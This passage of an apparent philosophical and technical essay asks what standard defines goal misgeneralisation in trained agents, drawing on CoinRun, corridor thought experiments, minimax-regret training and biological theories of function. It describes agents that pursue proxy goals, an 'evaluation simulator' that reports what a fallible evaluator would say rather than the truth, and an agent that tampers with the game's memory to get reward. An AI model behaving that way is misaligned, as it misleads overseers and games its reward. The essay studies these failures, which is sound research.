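The third condition requires only that the behaviour be consistent with "some other goal", and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several. The assistant's bookings fit the weights 1, −5 and 2, but they fit 0.999, −5 and 2 equally well. That difference doesn't matter, but in other cases the candidate goals are further apart. In a game they call Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield earns no points but protects the agent from the next monster. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

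During training, this agent's behaviour fitted a range of goals, from "prefer shields while there are monsters" to "always prefer shields". In the longer games, it took more shields than an agent trained on long episodes, but fewer than it would have taken if shields had been its only goal. "The goal it learned" is then a point on a scale between these two goals, and the definition doesn't specify how to find it.

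The third condition would exclude nothing if any goal could satisfy it, because even the agent that got stuck when its view was upside down could be described as competently pursuing the goal of staying where it was. Shah and colleagues therefore require their examples to involve a "non-trivial task" on which the model does nearly as well as possible, but they don't define "non-trivial". A theory of learned goals would need a list of candidate tasks that excludes artificial ones for a better reason than that they look artificial to us.

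### Naming one task as the trained one

One later definition makes the list of tasks explicit. It is meant for systems that learn many tasks and receive an instruction about which to perform. Let C be the set of tasks, and let π_c be the policy that the system follows when its instruction is to perform task c. M_c measures how far it achieves task c, for example by its success rate. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if C contains two tasks, c₁ and c₂, that can both come up in testing, such that:

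E[M_c₂ under π_c₁] > E[M_c₁ under π_c₁]

Under this definition, the system is supposed to be doing c₁, but on average it does c₂ better. The verbal version adds that the system was "successfully trained" to pursue c₁ and that it pursues c₂ capably. To apply the formal version, we only have to run the system and compare two averages, without mixtures, a prior or tuning.

But the inequality treats the two tasks differently because of how they are labelled. Once the coin has moved, the CoinRun agent reaches the end of the level more often than it gets the coin. With the same two success rates, the inequality holds and the agent has misgeneralised if c₁ is "get the coin", but the inequality fails and the agent has done well if c₁ is "reach the end". We can't identify the trained task by success in training, since the agent succeeded at both. We could say that the trained task is the one rewarded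 in training, or the one the designers had in mind, but then the standard is either the reward function or the designers' intention. The same choice arises in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which starts from two reward functions and designates one of them as the true goal.

This definition works better for a system that actually takes instructions, because c₁ is then part of its input and anyone can look it up. But the instruction still has to mean something definite in the new setting. In the gem maze, "go to the yellow line" wouldn't determine what to do, so we would have to look again at how training rewarded those words or at what the person giving the instruction meant.

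The choice of measure can also decide whether an agent counts as having misgeneralised. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent moved through a maze collecting keys and using them to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it had no use for half of them. Suppose there are ten keys and five chests, and the agent eventually collects every key and opens every chest. If M counts objects, the agent scores ten for keys and five for chests, and has misgeneralised. If M is the share of the available objects, the agent scores 100% for both, and the inequality no longer holds.

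## Using the training objective as the standard

The most direct replacement for the designer's intentions is the reward function used to train the system. On this proposal, a learned goal is wrong if pursuing it in a new situation earns much less reward than is available there. A reward function is usually code, so we can run it on a new situation without knowing what the designer intended.

But "the training objective" can mean either the rewards the system received or the reward function as written. The CoinRun agent never trained on a level with the coin away from the wall, so running past such a coin isn't a mistake by the standard of the rewards it received. It is a mistake only by the standard of the function as written, and the part of the function that makes it one played no role in training.

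### Two laboratories, one network

Suppose two laboratories each train an agent in a corridor of ten cells. The agent starts in cell 5, can see its own position and the coin's, and has five moves. In every training episode the coin is in cell 10. Laboratory A's reward function gives one point for touching the coin, and Laboratory B's gives one point for reaching cell 10. Whatever the agent does in training, the two functions return the same number. So if both laboratories start with the same network and use the same random numbers, they will end up with identical records and identical networks.

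Both laboratories then move the coin to cell 1. The agent walks right to cell 10, as it always has. It can't visit both ends in five moves, so its choice of direction decides its score.

| With the coin in cell 1 | Laboratory A (touch the coin) | Laboratory B (reach cell 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks right to cell 10 | 0 points: goal misgeneralisation | 1 point: success |
| Agent walks left to the coin | 1 point: success | 0 points: goal misgeneralisation |

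The second row describes a different network, one that learned to follow the coin. The training in either laboratory could have produced it.

The trained network is the same in both laboratories, so a strict native definition must give both the same verdict, no matter how much detail about the network's internal workings it includes. It therefore can't match the first row of the table, where the verdicts differ. Someone could defend the definition by arguing that both agents succeeded because both reached the cell they were heading for, but that would mean giving up the training objective as the standard.

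A wide native definition can match the table, but only if the "facts about training" include what the reward function would have returned in situations that never arose. If they include only the positions, moves, rewards and changes to the network, the two laboratories have the same history. (The mechanisms that produced the rewards may still have differed, which matters if the standard is the history of selection.)

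In the corridor, the laboratories' written reward functions differ, whereas in the gem maze we changed only what the designers had in mind. The table would be the same if a computer program had picked each laboratory's reward function at random from a list of a thousand. The reward function as written therefore supplies a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

Oddly, though, this standard depends on code that made no difference to the agent. If Laboratory A had swapped its code for Laboratory B's on the first day, every reward and the network would have been the same, but the agent's later walk to cell 10 would count as a success instead of a failure.

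The forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment* tries to avoid relying on the unused part of the function. If a system gets no further training in a new environment, its misbehaviour there depends on the rewards it received earlier and how it generalises from them, not on how we would apply the reward function to the new environment. The post therefore suggests classifying failures by their main cause. The main cause is the rewards if correcting a few of them during training would have prevented the misbehaviour, and the system's *inductive biases* (its built-in tendencies to learn some things more readily than others) if preventing it would have taken very different rewards. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it applies only once we have decided that the system misbehaved, and in the corridor case we are still trying to decide whether it did.

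### A definition without the word "intended"

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl and colleagues, gives a formal definition that uses the training objective throughout. It models an environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, including the agent's decisions and a utility U, which is the training objective. A distribution shift changes the probabilities of some variables' values. For example, an agent that answers questions about weather reports might start receiving reports from a hotter country.

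An agent, in this framework, is a rule that supplies a policy for each distribution. It is *robustly capable* with respect to U on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal by U on every one of them. Friedl and colleagues then define three further terms, in which Ũ is some other utility:

- *Goal-environment ambiguity*: on every training distribution, the policies that are optimal by U are exactly those that are optimal by Ũ.
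- *Substantial divergence*: on at least one distribution, every policy that is optimal by Ũ is very suboptimal by U.
- *Goal misgeneralisation* (their Definition 9): the agent is robustly capable with respect to U on the training distributions. On the new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to some other Ũ, but its policies are very suboptimal by U.

Laboratory A's agent fits all three if Ũ is "reach cell 10". When the coin is in cell 10, both utilities require the agent to walk right. When it is in cell 1, walking right is still optimal by Ũ but scores nothing by U. Definition 9 uses the phrase "the wrong goal" but defines it as doing badly by U, so it never refers to what the designer wanted.

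The definitions lead to a short impossibility result, Lemma 1. Suppose a training procedure may output any agent that is robustly capable with respect to U on the training distributions. Suppose also that the training environment is ambiguous between U and some substantially divergent Ũ. Then the procedure may output an agent that misgeneralises. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal by Ũ on every distribution:

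1. Because of the ambiguity, this agent's policies on the training distributions are also optimal by U.
2. The training procedure may therefore output this agent.
3. Because of the divergence, there is a distribution on which all its policies are very suboptimal by U. It can't be one of the training distributions, since the agent is optimal by U on those.
4. On that distribution, the agent satisfies Definition 9.

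The lemma shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training procedures have inductive biases, so they are more likely to produce some of the agents that do well in training than others. In the corridor, if we instead take "reach cell 10" as U and "touch the coin" as Ũ, every step of the proof still holds, but the agent that misgeneralises is now the one that follows the coin. The proof is symmetric between the two utilities, so U is the standard only because it was used in training.

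### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The paper is mainly about how to get an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers, always correctly in training. Later the agent is given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The agent could have done perfectly in training either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call an agent with the second policy an *evaluation simulator*. They prove in Theorem 5.2 that a training procedure that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake in training. They describe this as a risk of "misgeneralising to the evaluation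 simulator".

By the paper's own Definition 9, however, the evaluation simulator has not misgeneralised, because it is optimal by the training objective everywhere. The training objective in the theorem gives one point when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess. Suppose the engineer approves code with a subtle fault. The simulator answers "correct" and would score 1, while an honest agent that has spotted the fault answers "faulty" and would score 0. If most of the new code is like this, the honest agent is the one that competently pursues a different goal and does very badly by the training objective.

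The proof avoids this by changing what U stands for. In Lemma 1, U is the training utility. In the proof of Theorem 5.2, U rewards the answer that is most likely to be true given what the agent can observe, and Ũ rewards agreement with the evaluator. The theorem doesn't need this change, because the simulator gets a perfect score in training, and a procedure that may output any agent with a perfect score may output the simulator. But the result counts as misgeneralisation only if the standard is truth rather than the evaluator's feedback, and the reason for preferring truth is that the developers want honest answers. Calling the result misgeneralisation therefore depends on the developers' intention, which Definition 9 had left out.

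Under the theorem, the function that produced the engineer's marks rewards agreement with the evaluator, so that agreement is the training objective. The marks alone don't distinguish this objective from truth, because they always agreed with the truth as well. In the same way, the rewards in the corridor fit both laboratories' functions.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* handles cases like the honest agent by using two standards together. In its first scheme, a trained system's behaviour in a new environment counts as goal misgeneralisation if it is competent, undesirable and earns low reward under the original reward function. According to a footnote, without the "undesirable" condition a system could count as misaligned while being aligned with human values overall, "which seems strange".

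| Competent behaviour in a new situation | Label in the forum post's scheme | Label under Definition 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted, high reward | Aligned | Not misgeneralisation |
| Unwanted, high reward | Misspecified reward | Not misgeneralisation |
| Unwanted, low reward | Goal misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Wanted, low reward | Aligned | Goal misgeneralisation |

The definitions disagree only in the last row. Anyone who defines misgeneralisation by the training objective alone has to accept that some misgeneralisation is welcome. This position is coherent. It treats "misgeneralisation" as a technical term for any departure from the reward function, good or bad. But researchers who use the term are usually worried about systems that do harm, not about an honest agent that defies a mistaken evaluator.

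### Rare levels that separate two goals

Definition 9 requires the agent to be optimal throughout training. In practice, training may include a few levels where pursuing the proxy goal works badly, and the agent may fail in those levels without losing much reward overall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, examines how rare such levels have to be before ordinary training can miss them.

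They consider a true goal R, which is also the training reward function, and a proxy goal R̃. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for R. It is *C-distinguishing* if some proxy-optimal policy scores more than C below the best possible score under R. In Laboratory A's corridor, a level with the coin in cell 10 is non-distinguishing. With the coin in cell 1, going to cell 10 loses a whole point, so the level is C-distinguishing for, say, C = 0.5. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the later levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

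Ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to find the policy with the highest average reward over the training levels. It rarely finds the best one, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy whose average is within a tolerance ε of the maximum. Their Theorem 1 states that, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and α is no greater than ε, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy after the shift but falls more than βC short of the best possible score under R.

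Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02, or 2% of the maximum score. A policy that always pursues the proxy scores perfectly in the other 99% of levels. Even if it scores zero in the distinguishing levels, it loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of the later levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy can lose more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Like Lemma 1, the theorem shows only that training may accept such a policy. Whether training will find one depends on inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't model.

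Theorem 2 concerns a different way of training. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible score minus the score that the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the expected score under R, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An imaginary adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximises the policy's average regret. *Minimax expected regret* training aims to find the policy with the lowest average regret in this worst case. According to Theorem 2, any policy within ε of that minimum is within ε of the highest possible score on every mix of levels. If ε is 0.02, the policy's expected score is at most 0.02 below the highest possible, even if all the later levels are distinguishing.

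The proof depends on the policy being able to see which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within 0.02 of that has a worst-case regret of at most 0.02. The proxy-following policy that lost only 0.01 on average fails this test, because an adversary in Laboratory A would put the coin in cell 1 every time, and the policy's regret would be 1.

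In Laboratory B, the same policy would have no regret wherever the coin was. The adversary's challenges depend on the reward function as written, so this kind of training would give the two laboratories different records and probably different networks. It is designed to find the situations in which the two functions disagree. Once the agent has trained in them, swapping the laboratories' code would change what happens to the agent.

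### Finding the rare levels in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the two kinds of training in three grid-world games. In the first, a mouse earned a point for reaching cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in the non-distinguishing levels and usually elsewhere in the distinguishing levels. In the second, the cheese was either on a dish or away from it. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game, with three keys and ten chests in the non-distinguishing levels and ten keys and three chests in the distinguishing levels.

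They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and measured the agents' scores on 256 distinguishing levels. For ordinary training, they drew levels at random in fixed proportions. For regret-based training, they used two methods that approximate the adversary. One stores levels in which the agent's regret appears to be high and trains on those more often. The other, called ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the stored levels.

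With ordinary training, agents misgeneralised in the corner game and the keys game until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent it. All the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralisation in the corner game at 1%, and some did so at lower percentages. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret performed best, and was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

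When the original training levels contained no distinguishing ones, the methods had none to find. The standard version of ACCEL couldn't create any either, because its alterations never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed alterations that did, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even then.

The researchers calculated regret exactly by using a program that solved each maze and worked out how much reward was available. This is seldom possible outside simple games, so they also tried an estimate based on the agent's highest past score in each level. In the keys game, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high score in them by chance, which made the estimate unreliable. Because the estimate uses only the rewards the agent has received, rather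 than the reward function as written, it can miss what the function would have offered for behaviour the agent never tried, even in levels it has played.

The experiments show that a reward function can guide an agent in rare situations if training reaches them, but not that the guidance is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume "a reliable reward signal in favor of the true goal" in the distinguishing levels, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be misspecified in such cases. This assumption would be unnecessary if the reward function as written were the only standard, because a function can't be unreliable by comparison with itself. The assumption makes sense only if the true goal is something else that the function is supposed to capture. The researchers suggest that future methods might treat the true goal as underspecified in these rare levels and look for safe behaviour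 despite the uncertainty.

### How far a reward function extends

In the discussion of *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a member of Langosco's group tied misgeneralisation to the training objective. This member had two doubts about the group's own definition. One was that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution.

Suppose Laboratory B builds a corridor of twelve cells. Its code might give a point for being in cell 10 or for being in the last cell. These were the same cell in training, but an agent that stops at cell 10 in the longer corridor succeeds by one version and fails by the other. We can read the code to find out which version the laboratory used. But the programmer may never have considered longer corridors, and may have typed "10" just because it was shorter. Whether the agent has misgeneralised would then depend on an arbitrary choice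 of notation.

A defender of the training objective can accept this, because the code still gives an answer. The standard is harder to apply when the reward comes from people. The labellers who compared InstructGPT's answers had no written function covering every possible question. To extend their judgements to a new question, we have to ask how they would have scored the answers, which may depend on whether they were tired, how long they had, and whether an expert had pointed out the mistakes. Labellers imagined under different conditions could disagree about the new question and still match every score the real ones gave. We could choose the conditions that best reflect what the labelling was meant to measure, but this would bring back the designer's intention.

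*Outer vs inner misalignment* argues that applying the original reward function in a new environment makes sense when that environment is similar to the old one, as when a Go program that trained against other programs plays a human, or when the function is fairly general. But if a system moves from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to another, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the function, even for human evaluators. This blurs the distinction between a bad reward and bad generalisation. The post considers alignment failures most worrying under these large shifts, where the training objective is a less clear standard.

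The second doubt was whether a learned goal and a reward function are the same kind of thing. The CoinRun reward function depends only on what happens in the game, but an agent's internal model of the world might include things outside the game, such as the computer running it. If the agent's goal concerned those things, it would need inputs that the reward function doesn't have. Even within the game, a goal might concern a whole sequence of events. *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives the example "never steal money", which is easier to express as a condition on everything an agent does than as a feature of any single state.

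If the two are different kinds of thing, we can't test whether they are equal input by input, but we can compare the behaviour each calls for. Friedl and colleagues' definitions do this by comparing sets of optimal policies. But they assume that the agent and its developers describe the environment with the same variables, and leave cases where this fails to future work. An agent with a goal about the computer running the game might behave identically to a coin-seeker in every situation the developers' variables can describe. Under Definition 9, there could then be no misgeneralisation, however different the two goals were.

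### What unlimited training would produce

Another proposal in the discussion of *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* was to judge a system against what unlimited data and training would have produced. This seems to avoid extending the reward function by hand.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for much longer in the dish game, ordinary training became slightly more robust to goal misgeneralisation, but some of their training levels put the cheese and the dish in different places. In the corridor, unlimited training with the coin in cell 10 would only produce more identical rewards. The procedure might always settle on walking right, because its inductive biases favour that. By the proposed standard, Laboratory A's agent would then be ideal, and an agent that followed the coin would have misgeneralised.

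To get the expected verdict for Laboratory A, the unlimited data must include coins in other cells. Suppose they appear in all ten. Since the agent can see the coin, the ideal policy for Laboratory A is to go to it whenever it is within reach. For Laboratory B, the ideal policy is to go to cell 10 every time. These policies are ideal however often the coin appears in each cell, as long as it appears in all of them. They are also the policies that do best by each reward function as written, so unlimited training adds only a choice of situations.

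When the agent can't see everything, the standard also depends on the proportions chosen for the unlimited data. Suppose Laboratory A's agent can't see the coin, which is always in cell 1 or cell 10. If the coin is in cell 10 in 80% of the unlimited data, the ideal policy is to walk right, for an average score of 0.8. If it is in cell 10 in 20% of the data, the ideal policy is to walk left. The same agent, trained in the same way with the same reward function, meets the standard in one case and falls short in the other.

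The participant who made the proposal also considered defining perfect generalisation as the best possible performance on all available data, but called this "brittle" because someone could always produce more data. If Laboratory A added its first level with a coin in cell 1 a year after training, a perfect agent would become imperfect under this definition, even though neither the agent nor its training had changed.

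We could also choose the situations by including every possible one. But even Theorem 2's guarantee, which covers every mix of levels, is limited to levels in the space that the researchers specified. If the coin is always in cell 10 in that space, the guarantee is worthless to Laboratory A. Or we could use the situations that the agent meets after training. These don't depend on anyone's wishes about the agent's goal, but they aren't facts about its training either, so a wide native definition can't take its standard from them.

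## Using the history of selection as the standard

People sometimes describe human beings as a case of goal misgeneralisation, because evolution selected for reproductive fitness but humans ended up pursuing things like pleasure and status. *Scheming AIs* (2023) mentions condoms, which people can use to pursue those goals while having fewer children, and leaves open whether this is a real example or only an analogy. If it is a real example, the obvious standard is the history of selection, since nobody wrote a reward function for evolution.

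Langosco and colleagues give "eat rich food" as an example of a proxy for fitness. They also cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward if they train on a proxy for it. An ancestor who ate because she was hungry probably left more descendants than she would have by calculating how each meal affected her fitness. So having a proxy goal isn't in itself a mistake, but it becomes harmful when the environment changes and pursuing the proxy no longer increases fitness.

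Nate Soares, whose post started the dispute about the word "misgeneralisation", rejects the evolutionary example. He argues that a primate that invents condoms isn't misgeneralising its concept of fitness, because it never really had that concept and wasn't pursuing even the fragments of it that it had. This is a good objection to the idea that the primate extended a concept wrongly. But a heart that can't pump blood has failed at something, even though it has no concept of circulation, and philosophers of biology have a theory of what it has failed at.

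### Functions that nobody intended

According to the *selected-effects theory*, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they spread because they pumped, so the noise is only a by-product. The philosopher Larry Wright developed an early version in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* presents it, the function of X is Z if and only if:

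1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

This account has trouble with broken parts, since a heart that can't pump doesn't have pumping as a result. It also counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a well-known counterexample in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, though poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

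Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replaced Wright's formula with a requirement that selection favoured earlier traits of the same type. On Neander's definition, an organ's function is whatever such organs did that helped an organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what earlier glands did. We can therefore call the gland faulty without supposing that anyone designed it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that the theory needs only a selection history of the right kind, with no prior interpretation of what the mechanism's states represent. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) criticise the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but they call it the most widely accepted account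 of its type.

Functions in this sense are descriptive. If sexual desire has the function of producing children, it doesn't follow that people ought to have children, or that a couple using a condom are doing something wrong. The theory offers a standard that a trait can fail to meet. That is less than the word "wrong" usually suggests, but it might be enough to define goal misgeneralisation.

### From organs to trained networks

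Butlin argues that learning from feedback creates functions in much the same way. Training preserves some of a network's features and modifies others according to their effects, even though the network has no offspring. A feature that persists has the function of producing the effect that made it persist. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly holds that the function of a language model's connections depends on their role in reducing its errors during training.

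Butlin doesn't discuss goal misgeneralisation, but his account extends to CoinRun as follows:

1. An early version of the network makes fairly random moves, and some of them happen to take the character to the coin.
2. Contact with the coin makes the game return a reward of 10.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that the moves leading up to the reward become more likely.
4. Over many levels, the network acquires a disposition to run right and jump over obstacles. The disposition persists because it keeps leading to coins.
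5. The function of the disposition is therefore to get the character to the coin.
6. When the experimenters move the coin, the disposition no longer has this effect, so it fails to perform its function.

These steps depend on how the network was trained, not on what anyone wanted, so the standard could support only a wide native definition. Suppose a randomly generated file happened to match the trained network exactly. It would run past coins in the same way, but it would have no function to fail at. Philosophers know this problem from Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a living man that forms by chance in a swamp and whose organs have no functions on the selected-effects theory.

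A less fanciful case is a second network that learns to copy the CoinRun agent's moves. Butlin argues that mimics of this kind aren't agents, because their training was never sensitive to what the moves achieve. Training would have preserved the mimic's features because they helped it match the original's moves. If the original would have run past a coin, the mimic functions correctly by running past it too.

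The comparison with natural selection has limits. *Models don't get reward* warns against imagining that training picks evenly from all the networks that would score well. Training adjusts a network in small steps and tends to end up at solutions surrounded by other fairly good ones. In CoinRun, the reward explains why the agent reached the coin, but not why it did so by running right instead of looking for the coin, since both earned the same reward.

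### The frog and the fly

Step 5 names the coin, but in training every trip to the coin was also a trip to the right-hand end of the level. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty about frogs. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that in its natural habitat, all such things were flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things then helped the frog's ancestors equally, because they were the same snaps. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the mechanism's function is to catch flies, but not if its function is to catch small, dark, moving things.

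Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that selection for catching flies isn't automatically selection for catching "ambient black nuisances", even where the two always coincide. He doubts that natural selection can distinguish between them. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini call Darwin's theory "virtually identical" to B. F. Skinner's theory of learning by reinforcement. They mean this as a criticism of Darwin, since they think hardly anyone still believes Skinner. But engineers do train networks by reinforcement, whether or not animals learn as Skinner thought, so the frog problem applies directly to CoinRun.

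The usual reply uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated with a child's toy. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels, separated by two layers with holes in them, the lower layer having smaller holes. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. After a good shake, all the balls at the bottom are small and red. There has been selection *of* red balls, but selection *for* small ones, because the balls fell through due to their size and would have done so whatever their colour.

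CoinRun's reward function works like the layers of the toy. Touching a coin away from the wall would have earned 10, and touching the wall alone would have earned nothing. So there was selection for reaching the coin, but only selection of reaching the wall. This standard also distinguishes the two laboratories with identical networks. Their records match, but contact with the coin caused the rewards in one laboratory's training, and arrival at cell 10 caused them in the other's.

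The distinction doesn't help in the maze with the yellow gem. If the game rewarded contact with a particular object, however that object was drawn, then neither its colour nor its shape caused the reward, and both were like the redness of the small balls. The history therefore gives no reason to prefer either the red line or the yellow gem over the other.

The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* objects that being "for" something is part of how an investigator thinks, not a property of the things that nature selects. But on Sober's account, "selection for" only picks out causes, and which event made CoinRun's code return 10 doesn't depend on what an investigator thinks.

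### Where to stop along the causal chain

Sober's distinction works for the wall, which was merely next to the coin, but it works less well for moving right, which took the agent to the coin and so helped cause the reward. This matters because Langosco and colleagues found evidence that their agent had learned to move right, not to head for the wall.

Neander illustrates the difficulty with a gene in an antelope. The gene alters the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then climb to higher ground and reach richer pasture, which improves its health and its chances of having offspring. Natural selection favoured the gene because of all of these effects. CoinRun has a similar chain of effects: moving right led to contact with the coin, which led to a reward of 10, which led the algorithm to strengthen the connections that produced the movement.

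We might try to isolate one link by applying Sober's test again. The coin seems to count rather than moving right, because moving right without reaching the coin would have earned nothing, while reaching a coin by moving left would have earned 10. But by the same test, the reward counts rather than the coin, because training wouldn't have reinforced contact with the coin if it had produced no reward, and if a reward had arrived without a coin, training would have reinforced whatever came before. The philosophers Goode and Griffiths used an argument of this form to ridicule the standard reply to Fodor. As Artiga explains, it would show that a frog represents a fly as a "fitness-enhancing thing", and that every other representation in nature has the same content.

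Whether a behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on the choice of link. For example, three agents might behave differently in a new level. The first runs past the coin to the end. The second stops halfway at a decoy that looks exactly like a coin but gives no reward. The third stays at the start and alters the game's memory so that it receives a reward.

| What training selected for | Runs past the coin | Stops at the decoy | Alters its reward |
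|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right as far as possible | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Reaching something that looks like a coin | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Touching a coin | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Receiving a reward | Failure | Failure | Success |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering, which is what the third agent does, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The bottom row of the table rules this out. *Scheming AIs* has a similar problem distinguishing models that have learned the specified goal from models that haven't. It concludes that the answer depends on "how you carve out the 'reward process'" that stays fixed when we imagine other situations.

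Some ocean bacteria are in a situation similar to the CoinRun agent's. They need to avoid oxygen, and their internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is also down towards oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Fred Dretske, who introduced the example into philosophy, hoped it would be a case of "nature's way of making a mistake". He concluded that it wasn't a clear case, because the magnets' function might be to indicate magnetic north, which they still did correctly, at least if the local field is what matters.

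Millikan and Neander disagree about such cases. Millikan asks what had to be true for earlier behaviour of this kind to bring its benefit. The bacteria benefited only where there was less oxygen, so the magnets are supposed to lead them there. By the same reasoning, running right is supposed to lead to a coin. Neander asks instead what a perceptual system responds to, since selection can't favour a sensitivity that the system never had. A frog's eyes don't respond to nutrition, so the frog sees something small, dark and moving, not food. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent generally ignored coins away from the wall, so training may have had little sensitivity to coins to reinforce. If so, Neander's account of perception, applied to the agent, implies that it was never supposed to respond to coins and didn't malfunction when it ran past one.

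Training with coins in varied places would change this. Millikan compares learned abilities to the skin of an octopus. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that matches the skin to its surroundings, so each new pattern has the function of hiding the octopus where it is, even if no octopus has been there before. An agent that had learned to follow the coin could similarly have the function of going wherever the coin is now. Both theories would then count running past a coin as a failure, but an agent trained this way seldom does so, which is a problem for a definition based on Neander's theory.

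Goode and Griffiths think we don't have to choose a single link. A neuroanatomist can describe the frog as detecting moving black dots, an ecologist can describe it as detecting flies, and a population geneticist can describe it as detecting whatever enhances fitness. Artiga replies that what the frog represents would then depend on the observer's purposes. He also denies that these are just different levels of description, like "red" and "coloured". Nothing can be red without being coloured, but a bear's coat can be warm without enhancing the bear's fitness. Similarly, a coin and a reward can occur separately, as in the case of the agent that alters the game's memory.

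An observer can have a purpose without wanting the agent to behave in a particular way. Someone studying the learning algorithm might naturally say the agent was selected for getting reward, and someone studying the game might say it was selected for getting the coin. But if an engineer chooses the coin because she wanted the agent to get coins, her intention has become part of the standard again.

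### When the reward is faulty

A history of selection includes any mistakes in the reward. Suppose CoinRun's programmers had meant to reward contact with the coin, but a bug made the game reward contact with the wall instead. Training would then have selected for reaching the wall, so by this standard an agent that ran past the coin to get there would be working properly.

The same holds when the reward comes from people. If InstructGPT's labellers preferred certain answers because they were detailed, then training selected for detail, and by this standard giving detailed advice on shoplifting is what the model is for. This standard has one advantage over the training objective, because we only have to find out what caused the scores the labellers gave, rather than imagine how they would score a new answer. But different labellers may have had different reasons, and several features of an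 answer may have contributed to one score.

So far, this standard gives no grounds for calling the reward itself faulty, but for animals, a longer history can provide them. Butlin describes a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. If the pellets are sweetened chalk, the bird's habit still does what conditioning favoured it for, which is to get the bird something tasty. But natural selection presumably favoured the bird's sense of taste for leading birds to nourishing food. By that longer history, the pleasant taste of the chalk is an error, even though nobody intended anything.

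Butlin points out that every real form of learning has a function, which comes from either natural selection or designers. CoinRun's reward function came from designers, so its bug is a bug only because they meant something else, whereas the bird's reward can be faulty regardless of what anyone intended.

### Using the same history for the goal

A definition of goal misgeneralisation also has to identify the learned goal. If the history of selection were used for this as well, the learned goal would be the same as the standard, and no system could learn the wrong goal. David Papineau, for example, holds that the content of a desire is the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. Butlin proposes that a system has a goal when learning has shaped its outputs for their contribution to greater reward over a whole episode, which suggests that reward is the goal. On either view, the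 CoinRun agent would be pursuing the right goal badly when it ran past the coin.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary animals, the kimu, illustrate what the history of selection leaves out. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation allowed some of them to see red. These kimu enjoy the sight so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, these kimu will eagerly run to it.

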